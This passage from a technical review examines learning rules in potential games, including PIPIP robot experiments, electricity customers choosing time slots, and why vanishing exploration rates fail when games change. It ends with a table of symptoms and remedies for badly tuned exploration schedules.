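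PIPIP helps here because robots must accept many small losses to cross the field. With an experimentation rate of 0.15 and the experiment's κ = 0.5, a robot that is not experimenting keeps a move that lowers its payoff by 0.05 about 45 percent of the time. Payoffs hardly differ far from the valuable area, so robots there wander almost freely.

The evidence is limited. Goto and colleagues show one run per setting and report similar results in several others, without giving success rates. They also added a safety mechanism to cancel moves that would cause a collision, which the algorithm in the theorem does not include. Because the exploration rate was fixed, the experiment tests PIPIP's way of leaving poor equilibria but not its decreasing schedule.

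### Electricity customers on an almost fixed schedule

Hu and colleagues simulated 100 electricity customers who each choose one of ten time slots. A customer in slot k incurs a delay penalty of 3ᵏ plus a price equal to the number of customers in that slot. The customers used the two-round rule with random draws at a rate of t^(−1/100)/10 plus a small term that quickly disappears.

Hu and colleagues report that play converges over 2,000 rounds to an equilibrium with 43 customers in the first slot, 37 in the second and 20 in the third. The costs are 46, 46 and 47, and nobody gains by moving. The counts could not have stayed exactly at these values, because about nine customers chose a slot at random in every round.

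This game is easy in that it has no inferior equilibrium. At every pure equilibrium, two of the first three slots cost 46, the other costs 47, and the potential is the same. The simulation therefore tests whether customers find an equilibrium, but not whether they can escape a bad one.

Experimentation greatly increases customers' costs here. The tenth slot has a cost of more than 59,000, and a random slot has an average cost of about 8,900. At the final experimentation rate of 0.093, random draws alone add about 800 per round to a customer's average cost, compared with a cost of only about 46 at equilibrium. A practical system would need a much lower final rate or would have to exclude the worst slots from random draws.

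Hu and colleagues also compared three decreasing schedules over the first 750 rounds. As they had predicted, the schedule that fell fastest converged fastest, but by the end the exploration rates differed by only about 5 percent. A fixed rate produced larger oscillations than the decreasing one. Since the decreasing rate was nearly constant, neither comparison provides much evidence about whether lowering the rate helps.

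Further tests included random errors in the payoffs. Errors of up to 10 in either direction caused oscillations and slowed convergence, and errors of up to 20 had a stronger effect. When the errors grew as 10 ln t, play no longer converged. To cope with such errors, the customers would have to average several payoffs before changing slots, as in sample experimentation.

### Why a vanishing rate cannot track a changing game

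Suppose the payoffs at (A, A) and (B, B) swap in round S, so that a pair at (A, A) now earns 0.6 and would earn 1 at (B, B). Under cooling at 0.6/ln t, the chance that the pair is still at (A, A) in a later round t is about (S/t)^(1/2). The pair therefore needs about 30,000 more rounds for an even chance of moving if the swap happens in round 10,000, and about three million more if it happens in round one million. At a fixed β = 11, it needs about 1,000 rounds regardless of when the swap happens.

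The same problem affects any schedule whose noise vanishes. If the game changes every L rounds and p_t is the chance of leaving an equilibrium in round t, the chance of leaving between two changes is at most the sum of L successive values of p_t. That sum goes to zero, even if the sum over all rounds is infinite. The players will eventually leave each equilibrium, but by then the game will have changed many times.

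If the two payoffs swap every 10,000 rounds, a pair that keeps β at 11 is at the better equilibrium about 85 percent of the time. Lowering β to 8 raises the share to 94 percent, because faster recovery after each swap outweighs the extra mistakes. A game that changes every 10,000 rounds therefore calls for more noise than a fixed game that lasts 10,000 rounds. With cooling, the pair eventually stops responding to most swaps and spends about half its time at the worse equilibrium.

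Old payoff records can be as harmful as a low experimentation rate. Under safe experimentation, two players who have received 1 at (A, A) will never accept (B, B) after the swap, because a payoff of 1 does not exceed the payoff they have stored. A higher experimentation rate would not help, since the players have to discard old payoffs, as they do under simple experimentation and PIPIP. Vanishing step sizes cause a similar problem for players who learn value estimates.

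Players can also reheat after their payoff drops, but they should first wait to see whether the drop lasts, since a partner's experiment may have caused it. Reheating only after a drop misses changes that only improve the alternative. If the payoff at (A, A) stays at 1 and the payoff at (B, B) rises to 2, players at (A, A) won't notice unless they keep experimenting.

Goto and colleagues also tested PIPIP in a changing environment. They removed the obstacles and kept the most valuable point near the robots for the first 300 rounds. The point then moved steadily across the field until round 700 and stayed there until round 1,000. The robots followed it, and the potential remained about the same throughout.

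The point moved only about 4 millimetres per round, taking nearly 70 rounds to cross the width of a square, so the robots could follow it through a series of small improvements. This is easier than responding to a sudden swap in the A/B game, where both players have to change. Goto and colleagues did not run another rule in the same setting, so the test shows that PIPIP can track a slow change but not that it does so better than the alternatives.

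### Players who enter and leave

Borowski and Marden analyze log-linear learning in games where players come and go. They keep β fixed and use their revision clock, which lets players on rarely used actions revise more often. They prove that, after an initial period that grows roughly in proportion to the starting number of players, the expected potential stays within a chosen tolerance of the current maximum, even as that maximum changes.

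The main condition is that at most one player enters or leaves in any time window of length Λ. The required Λ does not depend on the number of players, although players in a larger population make more revisions in that time. One arrival or departure changes the shares in a large population very little, and the players have time to recover before the next. The theorem also requires the potential to remain the same function of the shares. No population may shrink below a fixed fraction of the total, and players may not move between populations.

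Like Borowski and Marden's result for a fixed set of players, this one describes scaling but does not give a practical limit, because its constants are too large. Λ contains a factor of exp(4β), which is already about 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 10. They do not simulate arrivals or departures, so the rate of turnover the rule can handle in practice is unknown.

They calculate how extra players affect learning in a fixed game. Two groups of seven players choose among three resources, while a third group has no choice and adds nothing to the total payoff. For each rule, they set β so that long-run welfare is 98 percent of the maximum, then calculate the expected number of revisions needed to get close to that level.

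| Rule | β | Revisions with 1 bystander | Revisions with 500 bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard log-linear learning | 3.77 | 9,430 | 323,277 |
| Shah and Shin's clock | 2.39 to 3.72 | 1,325 | 15,550 |
| Borowski and Marden's clock | 1.28 | 743 | 743 |

Under the standard rule, the number of revisions needed rises in proportion to the number of players, because most revisions go to players who have nothing to decide. A designer with a fixed budget of revisions should therefore check which players receive them before adjusting the temperature.

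### Symptoms and remedies

Repeated runs can reveal that a schedule has effectively stopped exploring, or that a fixed rate is too low. *Hypocoercivity in metastable settings and kinetic simulated annealing* (2015) followed 100 copies of an annealing process. Under geometric and linear cooling, each copy eventually got stuck in one local minimum, and the share of copies in the global minimum stopped changing.

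| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs freeze at different outcomes | The noise fell too fast or started too low | Cool more slowly, reheat, or restart and keep the best result |
| Play keeps moving around a good outcome | The final rate is too high | Lower the floor, or stop experimenting if the game is fixed |
| Play is still nearly random when the budget runs out | The schedule falls too slowly | Start with less noise, or decay faster to a positive floor |
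| Every run settles at the same poor outcome | The rule itself favours that outcome | Change the rule or the payoffs, since a slower schedule will not help |
| Players keep switching even at a low rate | Payoff noise misleads single comparisons | Average more payoffs before each switch |
| Payoffs fall after the game changes and do not recover | The rate has become too low, or players rely on old payoffs | Keep a floor, reset the schedule and discard old records |
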